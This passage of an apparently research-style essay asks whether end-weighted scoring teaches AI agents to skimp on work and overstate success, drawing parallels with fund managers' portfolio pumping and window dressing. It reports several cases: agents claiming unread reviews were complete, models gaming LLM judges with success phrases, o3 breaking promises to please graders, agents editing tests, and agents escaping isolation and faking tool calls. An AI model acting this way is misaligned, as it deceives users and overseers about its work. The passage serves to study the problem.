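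A judge who expects a show but can't tell how much of it a particular run contains is in a weaker position. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows this for company managers who care about today's share price. They can raise this year's profit in ways that reduce next year's by more, such as cutting back on service that would keep customers loyal. Investors can't observe this, but they know it happens and subtract the right amount from reported profit. Managers still do it, because a manager who stopped would report a lower profit and investors would still subtract the usual amount.

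In Stein's model, managers keep borrowing until the last dollar added to this year's profit costs next year's profit

$$\frac{1+r}{1-s}\left(1 + \frac{s\,a}{r}\right)$$

where $r$ is the discount rate, $s$ is the share of their stock that they sell at today's price, and $a$ is how strongly this year's profit affects forecasts of later profits. If $r$ and $s$ are both 10% and $a$ is 0.5, they give up $1.83 next year to add the last dollar now. Managers who sold no stock at today's price would stop at $1.10, where borrowing begins to destroy value.

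The ten-step model has the same trap. Suppose the judge learns that the agent's last step always looks 2.45 marks better than it is. Since that step has a weight of 3, the judge subtracts 7.35 points from every score. The usual run now gets 14.70 instead of 22.05, which is correct apart from the extra weight on the last step. But an agent that put no effort into appearance and used the first best response would get only 18.00 − 7.35 = 10.65. The agent therefore keeps wasting effort on appearance, and the true total stays at 9.80, even though the judge is no longer misled.

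Lang and colleagues' ideal rater avoids this problem because they would know at once that the policy had changed. But training normally compares individual runs, and a judge who sees one plainer run can't tell whether the agent has become more honest or done worse. Stein's investors are therefore probably the better guide to training, even when the judge is intelligent.

Researchers studying elections reached a similar conclusion. Dubois describes models by Rogoff and Sibert in which voters are rational but learn only later how competent the government was. In these models, governments still overspend before elections to look competent. Nordhaus, however, expects such patterns to fade gradually as voters learn about the manipulation.

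Rational judges can also learn from the absence of a display. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models companies that, when hit by a temporary shock, invest too little to raise their earnings and show investors that they are financially strong. Companies with strong underlying businesses don't need to do this. If judges came to read a short, plain report as a sign of confidence, a capable agent would have less reason to embellish, but only if judges had other evidence that it was capable.

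### Will training find the strategy?

A best response is the behaviour that scores highest, but training may never reach it. Shifting effort to the last step is easy to learn, though. If an agent starts with even effort, moving a little to the last step gains three times as much score as it loses, and each further small shift raises the score until the agent reaches the best response. A procedure that reinforces slightly better-scoring runs can therefore reach it too. Training can even favour a peak when the rewards do not. This happened in the network that Veselý and colleagues studied, before they changed the training method.

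Developers often include a term that discourages the model from becoming too predictable or moving too far from where it started. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the reward as a contract and includes such a term, called entropy regularisation, in the agent's best response. The agent then chooses a run with probability proportional to $e^{S/\beta}$, where $S$ is the run's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the term. Given only the even run at 16.10 and the tilted run at 18.00, it picks the tilted run 87% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 59% when $\beta$ is 5.

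More elaborate strategies are harder to find because they may raise the score only when complete. For example, an agent that finishes a feature early and hides it until the closing demonstration will score higher if it remembers to reveal the feature, but lower if it forgets. Training can reinforce only what the agent sometimes does, so it can't reinforce this strategy unless some runs include both the hiding and the reveal. Polished reports and skimped early steps should therefore appear sooner in training than staged demonstrations.

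## Have trained AI agents been seen to do this?

In the ten-step model, an agent trained on an end-weighted score skimps on the early steps and polishes the last one. Researchers have found both behaviors in real agents, but showing that such a score caused them is much harder. The most direct test would be to train copies of one model against judges that differ only in how much weight they give to each part of the task, then compare the work. The best studies of training look at single answers, while studies of long tasks mostly examine finished agents, and developers seldom publish how they scored those agents during training.

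### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. One of their models read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

They trained the question-answering model against two different reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated a human reviewer. Reviewers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its task, and 0 otherwise.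 A program counted as truly correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and were paid more for correct judgments. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
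|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. These programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them.

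Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The programming reward counted only two easy tests, so a program could fail the others without losing any reward. This is the same kind of error as overweighting certain moments of a task, but applied to tests instead of steps. The experiment is good evidence that models learn to satisfy a partial check at the expense of what it leaves out. It is weaker evidence about today's agents, because it used small models from 2023 that gave one answer at a time.

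### Learning to announce success

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to simulate real software by predicting what the computer would return in response to an agent's command. An LLM judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. During training, the model began to insert claims of success, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

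The developers responded in three ways. For some of the data, they used a program to check whether the prediction was right, and this check made up a tenth of the combined reward. They required the judge to accept only an exact match wherever only one output could be correct. They also hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge, so that any self-praise in it could not affect the score. They don't report how common the phrases were.

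This is direct evidence that training on an LLM judge's scores can teach a model to claim success. But the judge scored one prediction at a time, so it had no sequence of steps to weight. The phrases instead exploited its tendency to accept claims in the text.

According to Yang and colleagues, a chat assistant called SALMON ended its answers with remarks calling them helpful or perfect, somewhat like a closing report, and its developers added a principle against judging its own performance. Whether this tactic works depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

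OpenAI has offered a similar explanation for why its o3 model made false claims about what it had done. Smyth and colleagues report that the company blames graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The company knows how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

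### Do agents learn what graders want?

An agent that acts on beliefs about its grader can adapt to whatever it thinks the grader weights most. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes this more likely. They used snapshots of o3 saved during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

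The researchers took two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described graders who reward finishing the task at any cost, and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could not complete without a certain file-editing tool, and made it promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

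| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot also had a much larger gap than the early one in a task that tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report. The researchers ran similar tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's average tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

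This is strong evidence that o3's beliefs about its grader mattered more as training went on. But none of the documents described a grader who overweights endings, and the researchers did not measure the quality of closing reports.

Smyth and colleagues describe a more dramatic case that METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated in 2026. OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their actions step by step, and they tried tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Agents that expect a judge to read everything may therefore falsify more of the record than its ending.

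### Closing reports on long tasks

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure a habit described in the Redwood Research essay, that of pursuing apparent success instead of finishing the work. It has five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. In each task, an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a one-page brief. The instructions ask the agent to report how it scoped its review. All the files for a task fit into the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

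Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and most of the others did not mention the gap, which made 80.4% misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had begun rewarding admissions of failure, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

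The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could also check what the reviews missed.

| Kind of review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of reviews that opened every file. Most of this difference probably comes from what the agents didn't read, not from the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% otherwise. The miss rate for all incomplete reviews, honest or not, was 57.5%, almost the same as for those with false claims. Incomplete reviews that honestly told readers about their gaps had the highest miss rate, partly because many came from the proof-checking task, where defects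 were hard to find.

These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues' results are a better guide to everyday work. They found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of the real reports they checked, and three or more such claims in 13.1%.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues categorized a separate sample of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Some claims belong to more than one category.

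| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | A plugin passed a test that used a stand-in for the real service. The agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 unfinished to-do items when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why an app was silent as the established cause. |
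| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent edited a list on the settings page but reported the change for a different part of the app. |

The 69.3% is a share of the false claims that users noticed, not of all false claims or all reports. Users are especially likely to notice overstated success because the software then fails in front of them, while a wrong explanation can go unchallenged for longer.

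Customer-service agents also falsely claim success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on simulated tasks such as changing flights and returning goods. When an agent failed at an airline or retail task, it announced success 45% to 48% of the time. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, this happened in only 3% of failures. Telecom was the only set of tasks with such a check, so something else about it could explain the difference.

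Advani also studied coding agents that work with simulated apps and record success or failure in a database. Of the failed runs in which the agents recorded a status, they marked 75.8% as successes. This figure excludes two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished, because their reports couldn't distinguish success from failure.

Advani then tested whether five LLM judges could tell false successes from real ones in the customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 with any of the instructions tried. The judges also rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. Training on these scores would reward agents for hiding failure, but Advani did not train any agents.

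Advani concludes that confident closing language misled the judges, but the study's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score from 0.576 to 0.640 but lowered another's from 0.573 to 0.551. Without the message, the judges still rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. If the only problem were that the judges gave too much weight to the ending, removing it should have improved their scores more.

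The ten-step model predicts both false reports and neglected work, but there is less evidence about neglected work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The builder could test its agent on two sample cases as it worked. The researchers then tested the finished agent on six hidden cases, which also covered requirements that the samples left out. In runs that had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples, the finished agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

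Some drop was to be expected because the hidden cases covered more ground, but a drop this large suggests that the builders worked on what they could see being scored and neglected much of the rest. This happened within a single session, so the result doesn't show what months of training on such scores would teach. It also compares visible and hidden cases rather than early and late steps.

### Agents that disclose the problem

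Some agents are much more open. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In a pilot with a small Qwen model, the agent said it had not finished in 23 of 36 runs. In the other 13 it said it had, but it disclosed the problem every time, for example by explaining that it had edited the contradictory test. Deception could still occur rarely, and Ghosh puts the upper limit on its rate at about 8%. When the instructions told the agent to say so if the tests could not all pass, it reported failure in all 12 runs with that instruction.

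Ghosh later studied 55 runs in which larger Claude models passed an impossible test by writing code that treated one input as a special case. When asked for a final report, the models disclosed this all 55 times. Claude Sonnet and Opus, which accounted for 52 of the cases, never mentioned it unprompted during the task. They mostly wrote no text while working, so they omitted the information rather than making a false claim.

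These agents were honest when asked, but most incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading even though the agents had been asked about scope. One possible reason is that a special case is a single deliberate act, while an agent that reviews hundreds of files has to keep track of what it skipped. Another is that Ghosh asked for the report after the work had passed, when disclosure could no longer make the agent fail.

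### Other ways to end up with a false report

An agent could write a false closing report even if its training did not favour endings. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did what it reported, in which case the scores would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks tedious enough for the agent to cut corners. They also consider whether evaluators rated confident reports above honest ones, but they tested neither explanation.

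Careless reading is another possibility. In a follow-up to the proof-checking task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file that contained a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and said it had checked it line by line. It may have recalled the standard argument instead of reading the one in the file. Advani saw something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest rate of false success among the customer-service agents. In its reasoning, the model explained why an action should have worked, then announced success without checking.

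An agent may also lose track of which files it opened, even though the files in OverclaimBench fit into the context windows. Delegation makes keeping track harder. In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that report back to the main one. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 out of 600 when subagents were forbidden to 195 out of 600 when they were required. The misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, perhaps because the main agent lacked information about what its helpers had skipped. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs because so many more reviews were complete.

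Agents have sometimes followed their instructions in ways the evaluator did not expect. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a one-page file of rules along with their tasks. One rule was to include a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and another was to do exactly what the task specified. The tasks did not mention the safeguard, but OpenAI's Codex added it. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex's code passed its own tests but failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests, and Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed.

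Imitation could also play a part. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people probably summarize finished work more often than abandoned work. A model could pick up the confident tone of summaries of finished work before reinforcement learning begins.

The direction of the errors might help to tell these explanations apart. A careless agent should sometimes understate what it had done, while an agent trained to write impressive reports should mostly overstate it. The classified claims from real sessions can't settle this, because users have little reason to challenge an agent that did more than it reported. A fair test would check every claim in a random sample of reports and count the errors in both directions. Even if overstatements far outnumbered understatements, the cause could be imitation as well as training.

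When they failed at the same customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 falsely announced success 13% of the time and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so 79% of the time. How developers built these models must matter a great deal, but the difference could come from the training text, the difficulty of the training tasks or the judge used in training.

### An experiment that varies the weights

None of these studies varied how much weight a judge gave to different moments of a task and trained agents against each version of the judge. The table shows how close the main studies come to this experiment in other respects.

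| Study | Compares different training or stages of training? | Examines long tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Partly, through changes seen during training | No |
| Højmark and colleagues | Yes | Partly, mostly coding exercises |
| Smyth and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Advani | No | Yes |

A decisive experiment could again use twenty unrelated contracts. The agent would receive them one at a time, answer questions about each and then write a closing report. It would need a limited budget of computation, so that extra effort on one part left less for the others. The researchers would know the right answers, so they could mark every step and combine the marks with any weights they liked. They would train several copies of the same model under each of these conditions:

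| Condition | Weights in the score | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Every contract and the report count equally | Basis for comparison |
| Late | The report counts ten times as much as a contract | Tests the main claim |
| Early | The first contract counts ten times as much as any other step | Shows whether any uneven weighting does the same harm |
| Peak-end | Only the best contract and the report count | Tests for neglect of the middle |
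| Random | One step, chosen afresh after each run, counts ten times as much | Shows whether the agent must be able to predict the heavy step |

The last step should be weighted heavily, because tripling its weight did only modest harm in the ten-step model. Each agent should receive its whole reward at the end of the run, so that the conditions don't also differ in when the reward arrives.

In each condition, a judge that checks every claim against the record would mark half of the copies' reports, and a judge that reads only the report would mark the other half. Without this split, researchers couldn't tell whether a judge was giving the ending extra weight or failing to check it.

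The most important measure is the average accuracy over all twenty contracts, because that is what the user needs. The researchers should also record how much of each contract the agent read, how much computation it used at each step, and how many false claims its report contained. A detector like the one Yang and colleagues built could help count the false claims. Each agent should also do a different kind of long task, to show whether the habit carries over.

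If the claim is right, agents in the late condition will read the contracts less carefully and get more of them wrong than agents in the even condition, but their reports will score higher. If both groups read equally carefully, were equally accurate and made equally many false claims, that would count against the claim. This evidence would be convincing only if training had clearly raised scores, since agents that learned nothing would also show no difference. If false claims increased by the same amount under all the weightings, but only when nobody checked the report, the cause would be the lack of checking, not the temporal weights.

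Researchers could run a less demanding test first by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would train one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders read only the final report, and another copy on documents in which graders read the whole trajectory. If the first copy then did sloppier work and wrote more impressive-sounding reports than the second, the model's behaviour would depend on what it believed graders read. Repeating the test on early and late snapshots would show whether this dependence grows during training, but not whether an end-weighted score caused the growth, because developers change many other things during training.

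## What do fund managers do just before a reporting date?

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy stocks or bonds. Every trading day, a US stock fund calculates the value of one fund share from the closing prices of its stocks, and investors buy or sell fund shares at that value. Researchers can therefore see how a fund did on the last day of a quarter and on the day after. Studies of AI agents mostly lack this kind of step-by-step record.

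Investors don't often learn what a fund owns. A US fund publishes its holdings as they stood at the end of each quarter of its financial year, and the list can appear up to 60 days later.

Managers care about both records because funds charge fees on the money they manage. Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues point out in *Leaning for the Tape* (2002) that calendar-year returns dominate press coverage and fund ratings. Managers' bonuses typically depend on these returns too. Differences between high returns also affect how much new money a fund attracts much more than differences between low ones do, so a fund gains the most from moving up a few places in the rankings when it is already near the top.

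Investors also respond to the list of holdings. Agarwal, Gay and Ling (2014), in *Window dressing in mutual funds*, compared funds with similar returns. A fund that disclosed ten percentage points more of its assets in the quarter's best-performing fifth of stocks received extra money worth about 0.6% of its assets the next quarter. Disclosing ten points more in the worst-performing fifth reduced new money by about 1% of assets.

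### Raising the closing price

Suppose a fund share starts the year at $100, and the stocks behind it are worth $120 on 31 December. The manager pumps the portfolio by buying more of those stocks just before trading ends, which raises their closing prices by 1%. The fund then reports a value of $121.20 and a return of 21.2% instead of 20%. Prices later fall back. If the stocks are worth $132 a year later, the second year's return is 8.9% instead of 10%, because it is measured from the inflated $121.20.

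Regulators consider portfolio pumping illegal. Anyone who buys into the fund at the inflated value overpays, including people whose savings plans invest automatically at the end of the month.

Carhart and colleagues looked for the rise and the fall in daily indexes of fund returns from July 1992 to July 2000. They measured each index against funds that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for funds that buy growth stocks, shares in companies that investors expect to grow quickly.

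| Size of companies held | Last day of year | Next trading day | Last day of other quarters | Next trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +1.74 | −0.96 | +0.87 | −0.83 |
| Medium | +1.57 | −0.78 | +0.69 | −0.82 |
| Large | +0.37 | −0.33 | +0.15 | −0.17 |

For the small-company growth funds, the four last-day gains add up to 4.35 points a year. Across all fund styles, Carhart and colleagues estimate the inflation at around 0.5% a year for large-company funds and well over 2% for small-company funds. Pumping would produce this difference, because small-company stocks are more thinly traded and the same order moves their prices further.

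The same pattern appears in the daily returns of 2,829 individual funds from 1985 to 1997. On the last trading day of the year, 80% of the funds beat the S&P 500, but only 37% did so on the next trading day. The funds that rose most at a quarter-end also tended to fall most the day after. On ordinary days, a fund that did relatively well tended to do slightly well again the next day. The reversal at quarter-ends suggests that inflated closing values caused both the rise and the fall.

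### Taxes, savings plans and the last half-hour

Taxes may explain the odd price moves already known in small stocks around New Year. Investors sell losing stocks in December to claim the losses against tax, and prices recover when the selling stops. But funds also rose and fell at the ends of March, June and September, which taxes can't explain. Regular payments into retirement accounts could also move prices, but they should do so at every month-end. At month-ends that did not close a quarter, the fund indexes rose by at most 0.28 points and did not fall back the next day.

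Pumping should also raise prices near the close of trading, because only the closing price counts. Carhart and colleagues examined stock trades from 1993 to 1999 and found that shares in the smallest fifth of companies rose 1.12% more than usual in the last half-hour of the year and 0.26% more than usual in the last half-hour of other quarters. The number of trades in that half-hour was 17% above normal at year-ends and 14% at other quarter-ends, but an insignificant 2% at other month-ends.

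The price evidence is less clear than the trading evidence. The smallest companies' shares also rose by an extra 0.22% in the last half-hour of months that did not close a quarter, nearly as much as at quarter-ends. For larger companies, the effect at those month-ends was about half the quarter-end effect or less. Some of the late rise therefore either has another cause that recurs monthly or comes from managers who pump prices at month-ends too.

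This evidence doesn't show who the buyers were, so to connect the buying to mutual funds, the researchers compared the stocks last disclosed by the year's best-performing tenth of funds with other stocks of similar size and recent performance. At year-end, the top funds' stocks were inflated by about 0.25% more than the others.

A fund can gain from pumping without taking part, because pension funds and hedge funds often own the same stocks. An official on an early inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, suggested in InvestmentNews' *SEC probing funds for 'portfolio pumping'* that some managers might know the market tends to rise at the end of a period and benefit without trading.

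The managers' own orders would be the best proof, but Carhart and colleagues could not get them. They do describe a Canadian case in which RT Capital Management admitted pumping share prices at month-ends and quarter-ends between October 1998 and March 1999, and paid C$3.08 million to settle. Investigators suspected its managers of placing some of the orders through outside accounts. If they did, the funds' own trading records would not have shown those orders.

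### Why didn't returns bunch around the index?

In 1997 the journalist Jason Zweig proposed that managers who were just short of the S&P 500 inflated their funds' returns to beat it. If he was right, unusually few funds should finish the year just below the index and unusually many just above it. Company earnings show the same pattern around zero and analysts' forecasts.

Carhart and colleagues found no significant jump in the number of funds that narrowly beat the index. They rounded 15,541 annual returns from 1985 to 1998 to the nearest tenth of a point, and 86 fell 0.1 points short of the index, 81 matched it and 74 beat it by 0.1. Managers might have aimed at the index and missed, since it can also move in the final minutes. A return of zero is a fixed target, but there was no significant jump there either, with 25 funds just below it, 31 on it and 34 just above. With so few funds, that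 test could easily miss a small effect.

The effect was largest among funds that were already winning. On the last day of the year, the top 5% of funds beat the S&P 500 by an average of 1.11 points, while the other funds beat it by 0.62. The next day, the top funds trailed the index by 0.64 points and the others by 0.35. Carhart and colleagues compare these managers to runners who lean for the tape at the finish.

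This fits what investors reward. Research that Carhart and colleagues cite found that mutual funds attract no significant extra money just for beating the S&P 500. But a manager near the top gains a lot from one more point of return this year, and probably won't be near the top next year, when losing a point will matter less. Because the reward rises more and more steeply with returns, managers have no reason to stop just past a particular threshold. The absence of bunching is therefore good evidence against Zweig's account of the motive, but it doesn't rule out that managers manipulated their returns.

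When the reward does jump at a cutoff, managers seem to aim for it. Kim (2020), in *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, studied the ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds. Managers inflated their funds' month-end values when they were likely to finish the month near the cutoff between two ratings. Inflating the values attracted more money, especially in the month of an upgrade.

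Later studies also found pumping at the bottom of the rankings. Patel and Sarkissian's *Deception and Managerial Structure* (2013) found that, among US stock funds from 1992 to 2010, pumping was at least as strong among the worst performers as among the best, and strongest among the worst performers with a single manager. Duong and Meschke's *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds* (2020) also found it most pronounced at both extremes. Managers of losing funds may pump to keep their investors or their jobs. Steeply rising rewards for top funds don't explain why they would do it.

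Colleagues appear to restrain the practice. In *Portfolio Pumping and Managerial Structure* (2021), Patel and Sarkissian found that year-end inflation was 45% lower at funds run by teams than at funds run by one person, and that it shrank further as teams grew. Patel and Sarkissian attribute this mainly to team members' influence on one another.

### Disclosing winners that the fund bought late

Window dressing changes the list of holdings, usually without raising the reported return as pumping does. Before the reporting date, a manager who has had a poor quarter sells stocks that have fallen and buys stocks that have risen. An investor who reads the list may then conclude that the manager bought the winners before they rose.

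Early evidence comes from a 1991 study of pension funds' quarterly holdings by Lakonishok, Shleifer and colleagues. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the study found that the funds sold more losing stocks in the fourth quarter. Tax is an unlikely reason, because US pension funds generally pay no tax on their investment gains. But the sales alone don't show what the managers wanted their clients to believe.

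Agarwal and colleagues looked for a contradiction between the list and the return. Their backward holding return gap is the return that the disclosed portfolio would have earned if the fund had held it all quarter, minus the return the fund actually earned:

$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{disclosed portfolio}} - R_{\text{actual}}$$

Suppose a fund starts the quarter with $50 in stock A and $50 in stock B. A rises by 20% to $60, and B falls by 10% to $45. The fund is now worth $105, so its actual return is 5%. In the last few days, the manager sells all of B and puts the money into A, and the fund discloses $105 of A. Anyone who had held only A throughout would have earned 20%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. If the manager had kept both stocks, the gap would have been zero. (The full measure also deducts expenses and trading costs from the hypothetical return.)

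A second measure, the rank gap, compares a fund with its rivals. Agarwal and colleagues ranked all funds from 1 (best) to 100 (worst) on returns, share of winning stocks and share of losing stocks. A fund that ranks 90th on returns but 10th on winners and 20th on losers looks suspicious. Its rank gap is its return rank minus the average of the two holdings ranks, divided by 200, or (90 − 15) / 200 = 0.375. The highest possible rank gap is 0.495.

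### Dressing or following a trend?

Some investors buy recent winners because they expect them to keep rising, a strategy called momentum trading. A momentum trader who moved from B to A halfway through the quarter would also show a gap, without meaning to mislead anyone.

Timing helps to separate window dressers from momentum traders. Momentum traders update their holdings throughout the quarter, so their exposure to recent winners should be fairly steady, while window dressers buy winners just before the reporting date. Agarwal and colleagues estimated exposure from how closely each fund's daily returns followed those of recent winners. Among funds with signs of window dressing, exposure increased in the final month of the quarter, and the increase was significant in five of the six versions of the test.

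They also expected more window dressing in December, when investors pay most attention to annual returns and the sales involved can look like tax-motivated selling. Momentum traders have no special reason to buy winners that month. Gaps were about 0.36 points wider in quarters that ended in December. This is evidence against momentum trading, but it does less to rule out a tax motive, which is also strongest in December. The increase in exposure at the end of other quarters does more to rule out a tax motive.

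The sample contained 59,060 quarterly reports from 2,623 US stock funds between September 1998 and December 2008. Signs of dressing were most common at funds that had done badly in the first two months of the quarter and whose managers had shown little skill. Part of the link with poor performance is automatic, because a low actual return widens the gap even if the manager does no dressing. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and control for past performance when they study new money and later returns.

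Window dressing also costs investors money. The 10% of funds with the widest gaps spent about 0.14% of their assets each quarter on trading costs from buying winners and selling losers alone. They often had to sell other stocks as well to pay for the winners. Funds with wider gaps also tended to perform worse in the next quarter.

Researchers disagree about how common window dressing is. Hu and colleagues (2014) analysed records of institutions' trades and concluded that it was not widespread. Agarwal and colleagues reply that only some funds do it, and that the trading records combined all the funds in a family, which could hide the few that do. The records were also sorted by calendar quarter, while many funds disclose on a different schedule.

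Patel and Sarkissian's 2013 draft found window dressing mainly at single-manager funds with middling returns. Managers of those funds sold more of the worst-performing stocks in the fourth quarter than earlier in the year, while management teams did not. The studies found that some managers dress their portfolios, but their findings differ on whether the typical one performs poorly or about average.

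### A bet on the next 60 days

Only some fund managers window dress, which is puzzling because all of them would do it if it reliably fooled investors, and none would if it never did. Agarwal and colleagues think the delay in disclosing holdings explains this. Investors see a fund's return as soon as the quarter ends, but may not see its holdings until two months later, when they also know how the fund has done since.

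Suppose a fund reports a poor quarter and later discloses that it ended the quarter holding many winning stocks. If the fund has done well in the time before the disclosure, investors may decide that the manager has become better at picking stocks. If it has done badly, they have more reason to suspect that the manager bought the winners at the last minute. Window dressing is therefore a gamble, because the manager has to choose the portfolio before knowing how the fund will do in that time.

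The researchers tested this by measuring how much new money each fund received between one disclosure and the next. They ran four versions of the analysis, using their two measures and two cutoffs for suspicious funds. After a bad delay period, suspected window dressers received less money than comparable funds in all four versions, and the difference was significant in three. After a good delay period, they received more money in all four, but the difference was significant in only one, so the evidence for this gain is weaker.

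A delay period also counted as "good" if the fund merely made money, which most stock funds do when the market rises. A dresser could therefore win the bet because the market rose, without looking more skilled than other managers. The bet may still appeal to a manager who has had a bad quarter and expects another.

The researchers checked whether investors were reacting only to a bad quarter followed by a good delay period. When they replaced the signs of window dressing with poor past returns, the extra reward for a good delay period disappeared. Investors therefore seem to respond to the mismatch between a fund's listed holdings and its return, not just to the sequence of returns.

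### Hedge funds and their missing losses

Hedge funds raise money from institutions and wealthy people, and they have more room to adjust their reported returns. Some hold assets that seldom trade, so their managers have some influence over how those assets are valued. The managers also commonly keep a share of the year's profits, often 20%.

Agarwal, Daniel and Naik (2011), in *Do Hedge Funds Manage Their Reported Returns?*, found that December returns were unusually high at funds with strong incentives and good opportunities to inflate them. The rise remained after they adjusted for risk, and it was smaller at other funds, so a good month for the whole market can't fully explain it. They found strong evidence that the funds had under-reported their returns earlier in the year, but only weak evidence that they had raised December returns at the expense of the following January's.

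Hedge funds can also push up the prices of ordinary shares they hold. In *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* (2013), Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues examined the 25% of stocks in which hedge funds had the largest stakes. These stocks rose by an abnormal 0.30% on the last day of the quarter and fell by 0.25% the next day. A significant part of the rise came in the last minutes of trading. The pattern was stronger for funds with more to gain from a higher ranking.

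Bollen and Pool (2009) found in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* that hedge funds reported far more small monthly gains than small monthly losses. The imbalance was absent at funds whose assets were easy to price, and in the three months before an audit. Bollen and Pool suspected that managers were reporting small losses as small gains to keep their investors.

Jorion and Schwarz (2014) objected in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting? Or Not?* that fees can produce a similar imbalance between small gains and small losses with no misreporting. Suppose a fund takes 20% of any gain but nothing from a loss. A gain of 1% before fees becomes 0.8%, while a loss of 1% stays at 1%. Gains between 0 and 1% end up between 0 and 0.8%, so a narrow band just above zero contains a quarter more gains than it did before fees. A shortage of small losses is therefore a reason to check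 a fund's valuations, but it doesn't prove that anyone falsified them.

### After regulators took notice

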